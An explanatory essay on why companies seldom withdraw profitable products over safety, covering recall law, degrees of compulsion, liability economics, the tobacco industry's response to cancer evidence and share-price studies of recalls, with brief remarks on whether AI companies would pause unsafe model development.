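# Why companies rarely withdraw products over safety, and what makes them do it

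## What counts as a voluntary withdrawal

Companies sometimes stop selling a product, or ask buyers to return it, because it turns out to be dangerous. Usually the product is minor, or the fault affects a single batch. Companies much more rarely give up something that earns a large part of their profit, and people disagree about what makes them do it. The answer is also relevant to whether AI companies would stop developing their most capable models if they came to think the work was unsafe.

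A common view is that companies withdraw products over safety only when outsiders force them to. One example comes from a fictional news report, published online in April 2026, about an AI company that halts its own work. According to the story, companies do pull products over safety, as Samsung did with its Galaxy Note phone and Merck with the painkiller Vioxx, but only under backlash, regulation or lawsuits. Even then they resist, most of all when the product is one of their most profitable. The story offered no evidence that anyone had forced either company. Checking the claim requires a careful definition of "voluntary", because the term's meaning in product-safety law is almost useless for this purpose.

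### Withdrawals, recalls and pauses

A withdrawal ends the sale of a product, either temporarily or permanently. A temporary withdrawal is called a sales halt. In a recall, the company asks buyers to return, repair or stop using units they already own. Companies often withdraw and recall a product at the same time, but a carmaker can recall cars to replace a brake hose and keep selling the same model. In a pause, a company stops selling, making or developing a product but expects to resume. Only this last term applies to a product that isn't on sale yet, such as an AI model whose training run (the computation that produces it) the company stops halfway.

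Official definitions of "recall" differ. The European Union's general product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), defines a recall as a measure to get goods back from consumers and a withdrawal as a measure to keep goods in the supply chain from reaching them. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees household goods, uses "recall" for all corrective actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*.

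The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the narrowest usage. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Firm-initiated recall* section, a firm may remove a product "of its own volition and under any circumstances", but the FDA counts the removal as a recall only if the agency sees a violation that could justify legal action. A company that pulls a lawful medicine purely on its own evidence may therefore never appear in the FDA's recall figures, which makes them a poor source on such withdrawals.

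How much a company gives up also matters. A core product is one that supplies a large share of a company's profit or that its future plans depend on. Many recalls cost a company far less than losing a core product would. GAO's *Auto Safety* (2011), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, includes examples of recalls over misplaced airbag warning labels. Even a serious vehicle recall normally means a free repair, and many owners never come in for it. On average, about 70 percent of recalled vehicles are repaired within 18 months. There can therefore be thousands of recalls without any company giving up a core product.

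### Who can order what

In the United States, the government's power to order a product off the market depends on what the product is. The FDA must approve medicines before anyone may sell them, but it told manufacturers in *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* (2010) that it had no authority to mandate a recall of a human drug. It could ask a court to seize the stock or issue an injunction against the company. Congress has since given it the power to recall controlled substances, such as opioids, but as of March 2026 that power did not cover ordinary medicines. A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives that month, the *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (2026), would extend it to all drugs. Industry lobbyists blocked an earlier attempt to do this in 2012, according to *US FDA Would Get Mandatory Recall Authority For Drugs*,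 an article in the Pink Sheet, a pharmaceutical trade publication.

The FDA has more power over other products. The reference article *Recalls by Manufacturers* lists medical devices, human tissue products and infant formula among the products it can order recalled, and Congress added food in general in January 2011. So the FDA can order the recall of a dangerous pacemaker, but it has to persuade the company or go to court to get a dangerous heart pill withdrawn.

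For vehicles, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall in steps that the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* lays down:

1. The agency makes an initial decision that a safety defect exists, sends the maker its evidence and publishes a notice.
2. The maker, and anyone else with an interest, may argue that there is no defect or that it does not affect safety.
3. If the agency still finds a defect, it must order the maker to notify owners and remedy the fault.

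*Recalls by Manufacturers* points out that a maker that challenges the order in court does not have to make repairs while the case is pending. A determined company can therefore delay repairs considerably.

The CPSC covers roughly 10,000 types of product, from cribs to lawn mowers. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, it can order a company to stop distributing a product, warn the public, and repair, replace or refund what it has sold. It can also forbid the company to make or import more. The Commission must hold a hearing before issuing these orders, unless it considers the product an imminent hazard and has already filed a court action over it. The Congressional Research Service describes that route as rarely used. The Commission can also ask a court to stop distribution while its own case is under way.

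The CPSC does not regulate aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a whole model through emergency orders or airworthiness directives, which are binding rules on correcting an unsafe condition. Such a grounding applies to airlines and other operators. It does not by itself stop the manufacturer from building more of the aircraft, although customers are unlikely to take delivery of planes they cannot fly.

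The European Union puts more of the burden on the maker. Its product-safety regulation does not cover medicines or food, so it is best compared with the CPSC's rules. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its product is dangerous must immediately correct the problem, withdrawing or recalling the product where appropriate, and must tell consumers and the authorities. A companion regulation on market surveillance adds enforcement powers (European Union, 2024). National authorities that find a risk must require the company to act, and if it doesn't, they must have the product withdrawn, recalled or banned from sale. The company normally gets at least ten working days to state its case. In an urgent case, the authority can issue the order first and hear the company afterwards, and unlike the CPSC, it does not have to go to court.

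### Why the law calls most recalls voluntary

American agencies hardly ever use their power to order recalls. NHTSA officials told the GAO in 2011 that the agency had only ever ordered seven recalls of vehicles or equipment, all before 2000. The GAO's yearly counts for 2000 to 2009 add up to 4,404 safety-defect recalls of motor vehicles, all of them legally voluntary. In 1,006 of these, about 23 percent, the manufacturer acted on the basis of an NHTSA investigation, and the GAO calls such recalls "influenced". The yearly share ranged from 15 percent in 2001 to 36 percent in 2008.

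Carmakers began the remaining recalls, more than three-quarters of the total, without an investigation. The law applies to these recalls too, though they look voluntary in the everyday sense. Under the U.S. Code, a carmaker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify both NHTSA and the owners. Carmakers can be fined for not disclosing defects, according to the consumer organisation Consumer Reports. A company that recalls its cars before any official contacts it may therefore just be obeying the law.

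When this duty begins depends on the product, which matters for judging what a company did. As the vehicle statute is worded, the duty begins when the maker *decides* that the defect concerns safety, so a company may be able to delay it by putting off the decision. The duty begins earlier for household goods. A company must inform the CPSC immediately once it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a defect could create a substantial hazard, even if its managers have not reached that conclusion.

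Many of the other voluntary withdrawals result from bargaining. According to the Congressional Research Service, the CPSC usually tries to negotiate first because it generally needs a hearing before it can order anything, and the company can then challenge the order in federal court. If an agreement falls through, the Commission may issue a formal complaint and begin proceedings, under a rule in the 2004 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. Both sides have reason to settle, because the company avoids a public hearing about its product and the Commission gets the product off the shelves sooner. The agreement counts as voluntary, though it has legal force. Once the Commission has announced it, the U.S. Code prohibits exporting the product for sale.

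The FDA works in much the same way. It describes a recall as an alternative to court action. In its 2010 answers, it wrote that manufacturers typically start voluntary recalls to avoid something worse. Its guidance on "voluntary recalls" also covers cases where FDA officials have told a firm that its product violates the law and recommended a recall.

A withdrawal that follows an official request can still be voluntary, because the company may have a real choice. How much choice it has depends largely on what the agency can do if it refuses. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulatory affairs, reported that the FDA had contacted the Standard Homeopathic Company about recalling teething products. The products contained inconsistent levels of belladonna, a plant extract that is poisonous in sufficient doses. The company had not agreed to a recall when RAPS published its report.

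### Five degrees of compulsion

Regulators' categories are too coarse to show how voluntary a withdrawal was. The FDA's archived manual chapter *Initiation of a Recall* separates recalls that firms initiate, recalls that the agency requests and recalls that it orders. An NHTSA brochure draws similar lines. Both group together all recalls that a company starts itself, whether it faced forty lawsuits or nobody outside the company had noticed a problem. A scale with five degrees of compulsion separates these cases. The examples are invented.

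1. The law or an official order compels the company to stop. *After a hearing, the CPSC orders a manufacturer to end sales of a heater that catches fire.*
2. The company agrees to stop after an explicit official demand. *The FDA asks a drug company to recall a contaminated blood-pressure tablet, and the company does so that week.*
3. The company stops under public outcry, loss of customers or lawsuits. *Two retail chains drop a high chair after videos of it collapsing spread online, and the maker ends the line.*
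4. The company stops on its own evidence, but expects a demand. *A carmaker's engineers trace a steering failure, and the company halts sales before NHTSA can work through the same complaints.*
5. The company stops on its own evidence, with no demand in sight. *A cosmetics company finds in an unpublished test that its best-selling cream may damage the liver, and stops selling it although every ingredient is legal.*

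The GAO's two groups correspond only loosely to this scale. An "influenced" recall belongs at degree 2 if the agency asked for it, or at degree 4 if the maker acted before the agency could ask. An "uninfluenced" recall could be at degree 3, 4 or 5, because the label means only that no NHTSA investigation prompted the recall and doesn't account for lawsuits or lost sales. A case can also move along the scale, as when a company halts sales on its own and later agrees to a wider recall that officials demanded.

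On this scale, the claim that companies act only when forced means that withdrawals of core products fall at degrees 1 to 3. A clear case at degree 5 would count against it. People will disagree about degree 4, because a defender of the claim can say that fear of a demand is also pressure. That is fair if the demand is close and specific, such as an inspection due next week. But if a possible future lawsuit is enough, no case could count against the claim, because every company that sells in a country with working courts faces some liability (a legal duty to pay for harm its product has caused).

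### Telling a forced withdrawal from a free one

A withdrawal is forced if the company would not have made it at that time without outside pressure. Nobody can observe what a company would have done without that pressure, but dates and documents can narrow the possibilities considerably.

To judge whether a withdrawal was voluntary, it helps most to know what warning signs the company had and when. A warning sign is evidence that a product may be harmful, before anyone has established that it is. If a company had bad test results for two years and stopped sales a week after a regulator's letter, the letter very probably prompted the withdrawal. If it stopped sales a week after getting the results, and the regulator first heard of them from the company, the withdrawal is hard to attribute to the regulator. But these records come mostly from lawsuits and official inquiries, and so mostly from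 companies that got into trouble. A company that acted early and quietly leaves much less evidence, so the available records probably overrepresent forced withdrawals.

It also matters what the company had been asked to do, and by whom. If it was asked only for a stronger warning label and it stopped selling the product, then it chose at least that further step. But many such requests are made in private. Given how the CPSC negotiates, a press release that calls a recall voluntary and mentions no demand is very little evidence of whether there was one.

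A company's rivals are the closest thing to a control group for judging whether its withdrawal was voluntary. Suppose four companies sell similar drugs under the same agency and the same courts, and a worrying study reaches all of them. If one stops selling and three carry on, the general pressure was not enough to force a halt, and the reason must be particular to that company. Its managers may have judged the evidence differently, but it may also have had a weaker position in court or a drug that was earning less. If all four stop in the same month, a common outside cause is much more likely. The comparison depends on the companies having the same evidence, so it fails when the one that stopped was the only one to have run the decisive trial.

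## The view that companies stop only when outsiders make them

In the strongest form of this view, a company keeps selling a dangerous product as long as the profit from doing so exceeds the part of the harm that it expects to pay for. Its managers may understand the danger and need not be callous, but they leave the harm that other people pay for out of the calculation.

### The rule in numbers

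Suppose a company learns that one of its main products is dangerous. The product would bring in $1 billion of profit a year for another five years, and it causes $2 billion of harm a year. A recall would cost $0.5 billion. Through damages and fines, the company ends up paying for 30 percent of the harm. (All these figures are invented.)

If the company sells the product for all five years, it earns $5 billion and pays for $3 billion of the $10 billion of harm, which leaves it $2 billion ahead. If it withdraws the product now, it loses $0.5 billion on the recall. The company is therefore $2.5 billion better off if it keeps selling, even though the harm is twice what the product earns.

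If the company pays for a share *s* of the harm, continuing to sell yields 5 − 10*s* billion dollars and withdrawing yields −0.5 billion. The two are equal when *s* is 0.55, so the company does better by withdrawing only if it expects to pay for more than 55 percent of the harm.

A company may not withdraw a product early even if it knows a regulator will order a recall. Suppose the order is certain to come in exactly one year. The recall will cost $0.5 billion whether the company acts now or waits, so the decision depends only on the value of the extra year. That year brings $1 billion of profit and $0.6 billion of damages and fines, a net gain of $0.4 billion. Waiting therefore costs the company $0.1 billion overall, compared with $0.5 billion for withdrawing now. It will wait unless the delay itself carries a penalty of more than $0.4 billion.

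| $ billion | Sell for five years | Sell until the order | Withdraw now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | +5.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Damages and fines (30% of harm) | −3.0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Recall | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Result | +2.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

If there were such a penalty, the company might withdraw the product shortly before the order arrived. That withdrawal would be at degree 4 on the scale of compulsion, but defenders of this view could fairly count it in their favour.

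The example ignores interest and any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay. It also leaves out past harm from the product because it assumes the company owes the same amount for that harm whether or not it stops selling. The history of drug recalls shows that this assumption is often wrong.

### Why a company pays for only part of the harm

Economists call harm external when it falls on customers or others and the company does not pay for it. In the example, $7 billion of the $10 billion is external. The economist Viscusi explains in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that, in theory, damages equal to the full harm would make the firm bear the cost and give it a reason to produce safer products. The company in the example would then lose $5 billion if it kept selling, so it would stop without anyone ordering it to. The view that companies stop only under compulsion therefore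 depends on there being reasons why the share of harm that companies pay for stays low.

One reason is that the company often holds the only evidence. To win damages, victims have to connect their injury with the product, and many never suspect the product. Ben-Shahar, then a law professor at the University of Michigan, points out in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (2005) that manufacturers typically learn of a danger before the public does. If the harm is a common illness such as a heart attack, even a patient who knows about the risk can't easily tell whether the product caused it.

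When safety evidence stays private, the company also has less reason to find out more. A safety study is worth paying for only if the company would act on a bad result. If it would keep selling anyway, the study only adds expense and legal risk. vLex's legal reference work *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined* notes that the rule protecting later repairs from use as evidence generally does not cover post-accident reviews or studies, so the company's own investigation may help the people who sue it.

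Penalties also arrive late. Suppose courts make the company pay for 60 percent of the harm, but ten years after each sale. If the company discounts future money at 7 percent a year, those payments are equivalent to paying for about 30 percent of the harm today, and it keeps selling the product. An individual manager may discount them even more steeply. Someone who plans to retire in two years will still be there while the company earns $2 billion of the profit, but may be gone before the first trial.

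Finally, a company can't lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this limit mathematically. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything. In Shavell's business example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, but its expected penalty can't exceed $100 million. Shavell adds that drugs with harmful side effects could use up the assets of even large companies.

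The same limit can leave shareholders with a profit in the five-year example. Suppose courts are certain to award victims the full $10 billion, but by then the company has paid out its $5 billion in profits to shareholders and has only $3 billion in other assets. The shareholders keep the $5 billion and lose the $3 billion, so they end up $2 billion ahead, just as they would if the courts had recovered only 30 percent of the $10 billion.

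Economists have often treated a company that escapes a lawsuit and one that cannot pay damages as the same problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating the two in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. The difference matters in practice because larger awards can make up for victims who never sue, but a company with no money left can't pay a larger award.

Insurance only partly solves this problem. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that victims would otherwise have borne, so Shavell expects many such people to buy too little. A legal duty to insure helps if insurers can see how careful their customers are and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, fully insured companies may take less care than before. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (2005), Shavell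 adds that such financial requirements can also shut out worthwhile businesses that have few assets.

### Why a recall can make things worse for the company

A company that recalls a product tells everyone who has used it that it may have hurt them. Ben-Shahar gives the example of Baycol, a cholesterol drug that Bayer recalled in August 2001 because of a muscle disease. The label already carried a warning, and nobody had sued before the recall. Within a year there were nearly 15,000 lawsuits.

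This changes the arithmetic considerably. Suppose the product in the example has already been on sale for five years and has done another $10 billion of harm. If a recall raises the company's share of that past harm from 30 to 50 percent, it adds $2 billion in damages, and the advantage of selling on grows from $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion. If a recall always adds 20 percentage points, the company stops only when it expects to pay for more than 75 percent of the harm without a recall, instead of 55 percent. (This assumes that selling on would not eventually bring in the same lawsuits.)

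In Ben-Shahar's model, a company that has delayed a recall has even more reason to keep delaying, because the longer a product has been on sale, the more past customers a recall would alert. Tougher liability can also make companies slower to recall if it adds damages that they would owe only after announcing a recall, though damages that they would owe anyway make them more willing to stop. Ben-Shahar does not blame the profit motive, because in his model it would lead a manufacturer to recall the product at the right time if the manufacturer were liable for all the harm and victims and courts knew as much as it did. His evidence that recalls set off lawsuits is a handful of drug cases, however, which may not be typical of cars or toasters.

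A company may also remain liable after a recall for products that owners keep. Hua writes in *Product Recall and Liability* that a firm may recall too seldom if the law still lets consumers who ignore a recall claim damages. Spier, of Harvard Law School, likewise finds that a manufacturer left to itself has too little incentive to buy back a risky product, and offers too low a price when it does.

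Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence is meant to reduce the fear of lawsuits. Suppose a heater burns a customer and the company then redesigns it. Under the wording in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the customer may not use the redesign to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. She may use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that. The main reason for the rule, according to the official committee notes printed in Justia's *Rule 407* (2010), is to avoid discouraging people from making things safer.

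The protection has large gaps. It does not cover measures taken before the plaintiff's injury, so a customer burned by an old heater in May may be able to use the company's March redesign against it. Many owners never respond to recalls, so such injuries are to be expected. Courts also disagree about whether to admit recall letters as evidence. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2008) lists federal cases on both sides, and more recent rulings collected by JD Supra keep recall notices out. Texas's own version, *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*, makes a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser admissible to prove the defect.

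It is also unclear how closely the safety measure has to relate to the injury. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) contrasts two medical product cases. A federal appeals court excluded evidence of a new warning label on a cooling device and called the maker's motive for the change irrelevant. A federal court in Ohio, in a case about hernia mesh, required a causal connection between the injury and the later measure. A company deciding whether to recall a product cannot know which approach a court will take.

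Some courts make an exception and admit evidence of a safety measure if the government ordered it, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2005), because the rule excluding such evidence exists to encourage voluntary steps. A company that waits for an order may therefore lose protection it would have had by acting earlier. This penalty for delay probably does not outweigh a year's profit on a core product.

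Experiments suggest that repairs made after an injury may damage a company's defence less than lawyers assume. In *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures*, Chao reports two experiments he ran with a student. More than 1,700 mock jurors watched short videos of invented trials. In one, a tenant fell down a steep staircase that the landlord later rebuilt. In the other, a man hurt himself on a snowboard that the manufacturer later redesigned. In both cases, jurors who heard about the changes found for the injured person more often. But in the snowboard case they also awarded less, an average of $259,000 instead of $310,000, and blamed the rider more often. Neither difference was quite statistically significant on its own, but the resulting drop in the amount he would receive was. The staircase case showed no such effect.

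Even if a recall could never be used against a company in court, it would still attract publicity. In Ben-Shahar's model, Rule 407 completely removes the distortion if it stops a recall from leading to any additional successful lawsuits. He concedes that a recall may still alert victims, whose lawyers can then look for other evidence. The Baycol suits were filed even though Rule 407 had been in force for decades.

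### Customers who switch to a rival

A company that stops alone may give up its profit and prevent very little harm. Suppose a company withdraws its product and 90 percent of its customers switch to rivals' equally dangerous products. In the five-year example, the company gives up $5 billion of profit to prevent $1 billion of the $10 billion of harm. People make the same argument about competing AI companies.

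*Written Direct Testimony of Jeffrey E. Harris, M.D., Ph.D* describes four firms that would all earn more if each sold fewer widgets. None of them will cut back unless it can be sure the others will too, because its rivals would sell more and take the benefit. Harris, an economist and practising physician, was an expert witness for the US government in its case against Philip Morris and other cigarette makers. He used the example to explain how firms collude against consumers, but it applies just as well to a firm that wants to sell less for the sake of safety.

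Competition can also make products safer. In his second example, the four firms can keep selling a cheap, inferior widget as long as they act together, but each is tempted to win customers by developing a better one. So competition encourages a company to replace a dangerous product with a safer one, but discourages it from withdrawing the dangerous product before it has a replacement. Competition is least likely to prevent harm when nobody knows how to make the product safe.

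### Cigarettes after 1950

Cigarettes combined nearly all of these conditions. Four scientific reports in 1950 found high rates of smoking among lung cancer patients, according to Harris's testimony. One, by Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham, covered 684 cases and appeared in the journal of the American Medical Association. In 1952, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill followed with a British study that compared about 1,300 lung cancer patients with an equal number of other people. After considering differences such as age, social class and home heating, they concluded that the association was real.

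These studies looked back at what patients had smoked, and did not explain how smoking might cause cancer. In December 1953 Wynder and Graham published an experiment in which they painted tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice. Nearly half the mice developed skin cancer. Newspapers covered the result widely, and tobacco shares fell. American cigarette sales dropped by about 2 percent that year, their first fall since the Great Depression.

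The heads of the main companies met in New York three times that month. On 4 January 1954 most of them published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. *TIRC Announced* reproduces the text, in which they called their interest in people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

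Later that year George Weissman of Philip Morris went further and promised that the company would stop business if it knew its product was harming customers. SourceWatch's *George Weissman* lists him as a vice president at the time. This was in effect a commitment to act at degree 5.

All six major sellers had seen the same published studies, which makes them a reasonable comparison group, and none gave up cigarettes, their main product. Five had signed the Frank Statement. The sixth, Liggett & Myers, had not, and it had advertised its Chesterfield brand as having no adverse effects on the throat. For a while the companies did compete on safety, as Harris's second example would predict. Lorillard promoted its Kent filter as "health protection", and Viceroy was advertised as safer for the throat and lungs than other king-size cigarettes. Harris argues that the joint statement replaced this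 rivalry with cooperation. He was a paid witness for the government, but the advertisements and dates he relied on are public record.

Internal documents make it much harder to believe that the companies were simply unconvinced. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, a 2024 review, reports that the industry's public relations adviser, John W. Hill, persuaded the chief executives to fund science that sowed doubt rather than shun science. In 1958 three scientists from British tobacco companies toured American laboratories, including those of cigarette makers, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer. When the US Surgeon General officially linked smoking to cancer in January 1964, Weissman did not propose to stop business. Within three weeks he called the report a "propaganda blast" in a confidential memo,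 according to SourceWatch's *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's Report on Smoking*.

The public could not read most such papers for decades. Settlements in 1998 and a later federal racketeering ruling required tobacco companies to release them, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*. The settlements came 44 years after the Frank Statement, so an executive who was 50 when it appeared would have been 94.

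The tobacco case supports the claim that companies do not give up a core product on evidence of harm alone. It gives weaker support to the claim that outside pressure makes them stop, because the companies paid very large settlements and continued to sell cigarettes. This fits the decision rule, under which a company keeps selling unless the payment exceeds the profit from continued sales plus the cost of withdrawal. Cigarettes are also an extreme case because they were the companies' main business, many customers were addicted, and nobody could offer a safe version. A company with ten other successful products has far less to lose by dropping one.

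### Repeat customers and managers' consciences

One objection is that the rule leaves out the risk of losing customers for good and managers' desire not to hurt people.

The calculation can easily include lost trust, which also costs a company money. As Harris notes, economists recognise that firms care about reputation and goodwill, which eventually affect profits. A recall may also drive customers away. In the original example, the company would prefer to withdraw the product only if continuing to sell it lost over $2.5 billion more in business than a recall would. A loss that large is plausible for a company that sells many products under one name. But customers can punish a company only if they find out what it knew, so secrecy protects both its reputation and its finances. The case for relying on markets depends on whether buyers and investors punish companies enough in practice, which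 is an empirical question.

Conscience is harder to measure in dollars. Managers sometimes accept lower profits to avoid harming people, and this may well decide cases where the amounts are close. It is less likely to do so when they would have to give up $2.5 billion of shareholders' money, particularly if they think a rival would sell the same product to the same people. Companies also influence who becomes a senior manager. According to *Ashes to Ashes*, Kluger's history of the tobacco industry, ambitious officials were well advised at least to pretend to smoke, because otherwise colleagues might doubt their loyalty. People with serious misgivings about cigarettes were unlikely to do well in the industry.

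Defenders of this view can't explain away every withdrawal that contradicts it by citing conscience or the fear of distant lawsuits. To keep the view testable, they have to claim that conscience is too weak to make a company give up a core product.

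## The view that markets and courts make companies act in time

A more hopeful view accepts that companies act for profit, but holds that safety is usually the more profitable choice. Customers leave a brand that has hurt people, investors sell its shares and courts award damages. A well-run company anticipates these losses and withdraws a dangerous product before anyone orders it to. *Markets for safety* (2010), an article in the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's *Econ Focus*, makes the more cautious claim that companies that produce defective goods usually lose reputation and profit, though there are exceptions.

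People who hold this view can accept the decision rule and dispute only the numbers. In the earlier example, the company was $2.5 billion better off if it kept selling its dangerous product. Suppose a scandal over hiding the danger would cost it $4 billion in profit on the many other products it sells under the same name, but customers would forgive the company if it admitted the danger immediately. The company would then gain by continuing to sell only if the chance of a scandal were below 62.5 percent (2.5 divided by 4). For a famous brand with thousands of employees who might talk, the chance could well be higher.

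If this view is right, many withdrawals of core products should fall at degree 4 or 5 on the scale of compulsion, because good managers would act before the pressure arrived.

### Safety without lawsuits

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that customers and regulators already push the makers of widely sold products towards safety, and that lawsuits often add too little to justify their cost. (Shavell is also the economist who analysed companies that cannot pay for all the harm they do.)

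Supporters of this view cite sudden collapses in sales as evidence that customers punish unsafe products. Odwalla, a juice company, lost 90 percent of its juice sales in 1996 after bacteria in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Audi sold 74,000 cars in the United States in 1985 but fewer than 23,000 in 1988, after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves. A government study later attributed the problem to driver error, so customers can also abandon a product that may have nothing wrong with it. Customers reward safety too. Volvo can charge more for its cars because of their safety record, and Cirrus became the leading maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft partly by fitting a parachute that lowers the whole plane to the ground.

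Polinsky and Shavell expect this pressure to be strongest on products that sell in large numbers, because journalists and regulators watch these products more closely and their makers have more sales to lose. But Polinsky and Shavell concede that customers react much less when the harm is small, rare, hidden, hard to trace to the product or slow to appear. Cigarettes closely fit the last two conditions, since they cause common diseases after decades of use.

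To find out what lawsuits add, they look at three industries in which product liability grew quickly:

- Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The fatal accident rate had been falling since 1950, but it fell more slowly after liability became stricter.
- Makers of a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus faced an average of two lawsuits a year in 1978–1980 and 217 a year in 1985–1987. The vaccine stayed essentially the same.
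- For cars, a statistical analysis of 1950 to 1988 by John Graham found no measurable effect of liability on deaths. In five case studies of car and all-terrain vehicle safety, Graham concluded that other pressures would eventually have produced each improvement without lawsuits.

Lawsuits are also expensive, with the two sides together spending more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. Victims often have insurance that already covers part of their loss. Viscusi adds that courts find innovative products harder to assess than familiar ones, and a bias against new kinds of risk may discourage companies from introducing products that are safer overall.

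Two law professors, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that the studies can't show how safe products would be if nobody could sue. The studies compare accident rates before and after courts moved from liability for carelessness to stricter liability for defects, and victims could sue careless manufacturers throughout. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual, because aircraft makers already have strong reasons to prevent crashes and biology limits how far anyone can redesign a vaccine.

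Goldberg and Zipursky also think that customers learn of dangers too late. By their account, defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Customers and regulators often learn of a danger because somebody sued, so taking lawsuits away would also weaken market pressure and regulation, which Polinsky and Shavell mostly treat as independent. Goldberg and Zipursky cite a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who interviewed executives at large firms and found that liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, although the executives often couldn't tell what the courts wanted of them.

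Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reply to their critics in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*. They deny that they want to abolish liability for all widely sold products. They also point out that the critics ignore the costs of liability and cite no study in which it reduced accidents.

Goldberg and Zipursky make the stronger argument about the studies. An accident rate that barely changes when liability becomes stricter is weak evidence of what would happen with no liability. But neither side offers much evidence on withdrawals. Accident rates depend on thousands of decisions about brakes, guards and labels, most of which engineers make before a product goes on sale. A company can make those decisions well and still refuse to withdraw a product that turns out to be dangerous.

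The two sides also agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company harms strangers, such as the neighbours of a chemical factory, because strangers can't respond by buying from someone else. They also accept that lawsuits may help when customers and regulators miss a danger, but warn that judges and juries may miss it too, because they probably lack good information about the risk as well.

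### What recalls do to share prices

Share prices give a rough measure of how much a recall costs a company's owners. In an event study, economists compare the change in a company's share price around an announcement with the change in the whole stock market. If a drug company's shares fall by 5 percent on a day when the market falls by 1 percent, economists attribute the remaining 4 percentage points to the news. Averaging over many companies makes it less likely that an unrelated event explains the result.

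The fall in share price understates the full cost of a recall if investors partly expected it. Suppose a recall would cost shareholders $100 million, and investors see a 20 percent chance of one this month. The company's market value already reflects $20 million of the loss, so the announcement lowers it by only another $80 million. This matters more for carmakers, which often recall cars, than for drug companies, which rarely have a major recall.

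Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, applied the method to drugs and cars. An earlier version in the Federal Trade Commission's *Consumer Protection Conference* (1984) covers 32 announcements about drugs and medical products from 1974 to 1982. Over ten trading days around the news, the companies' shares lost an average of 6.13 percent relative to the market, and they fell in 29 of the 32 cases. The direct costs of the recalls, such as destroying stock, averaged 0.53 percent of the companies' market value, about a twelfth as much.

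The two economists never fully explained the gap. It presumably includes lost sales, expected damages and harm to the company's reputation, so a loss of twelve times the direct cost need not be excessive. They also chose to study large or hazardous recalls. More than half were in the FDA's most serious class, compared with less than 2 percent of the agency's recall reports in 1973–1978.

Shareholders lost the most, an average of 12.18 percent, when the company withdrew the product indefinitely. When the company kept the product on the market, they lost an average of 3.76 percent if the *Wall Street Journal* did not cover the recall and 6.36 percent if it did. The withdrawal figure comes from only five announcements about four products: Tylenol, Procter & Gamble's Rely tampon, Eli Lilly's arthritis drug Oraflex and a product of the drug company A. H. Robins, which appears twice.

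The results for cars have held up less well. Jarrell and Peltzman concluded that carmakers' shareholders also lost far more than the repairs cost. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reanalyzed the car data in a paper also titled *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* and found little sign of a reliable loss. Later studies usually find a loss, but a much smaller one than for the drug recalls. The table compares the drug result with three later studies described in *Product Recall*, a review of marketing research by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024).

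| Recalls studied | Trading days measured | Average change in share price relative to the market |
|---|---|---|
| 32 announcements about drugs and medical products, 1974–1982 | 10 | −6.13% |
| 153 consumer-goods recalls, 1996–2007 | 1 | −0.59% if the company acted before any reported incident; no significant change if it acted after one |
| 105 recalls by six carmakers, 2005–2012 | 2 | −0.89% |
| 612 recalls by 14 vehicle makers, 2009–2019 | 3 | −0.22% |

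The study of 612 recalls, by Vivek Astvansh and Kamran Eshghi, is the best recent evidence on vehicles because of its size. For a carmaker worth $50 billion, a fall of 0.22 percent is $110 million. That is a large loss over a faulty hose, but it would hardly affect a decision about a product that earns $1 billion a year. Some recalls lead to much larger losses. In the studies that Astvansh and colleagues review, the largest average fall was 17.36 percent, in a study of the Firestone tyre recall, though one study of food recalls found a gain of about 6 percent.

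*Product Recalls and Security Prices* examined 1,460 US recalls from 1990 to 2014 and also found significant losses when recalls were announced. Rivals' shares briefly rose, as expected if customers switch brands. In the 1984 drug sample, rivals' shares fell by just over 1 percent, perhaps because investors expected stricter regulation or began to doubt similar products. The evidence therefore conflicts on whether a company that withdraws a product alone helps its competitors.

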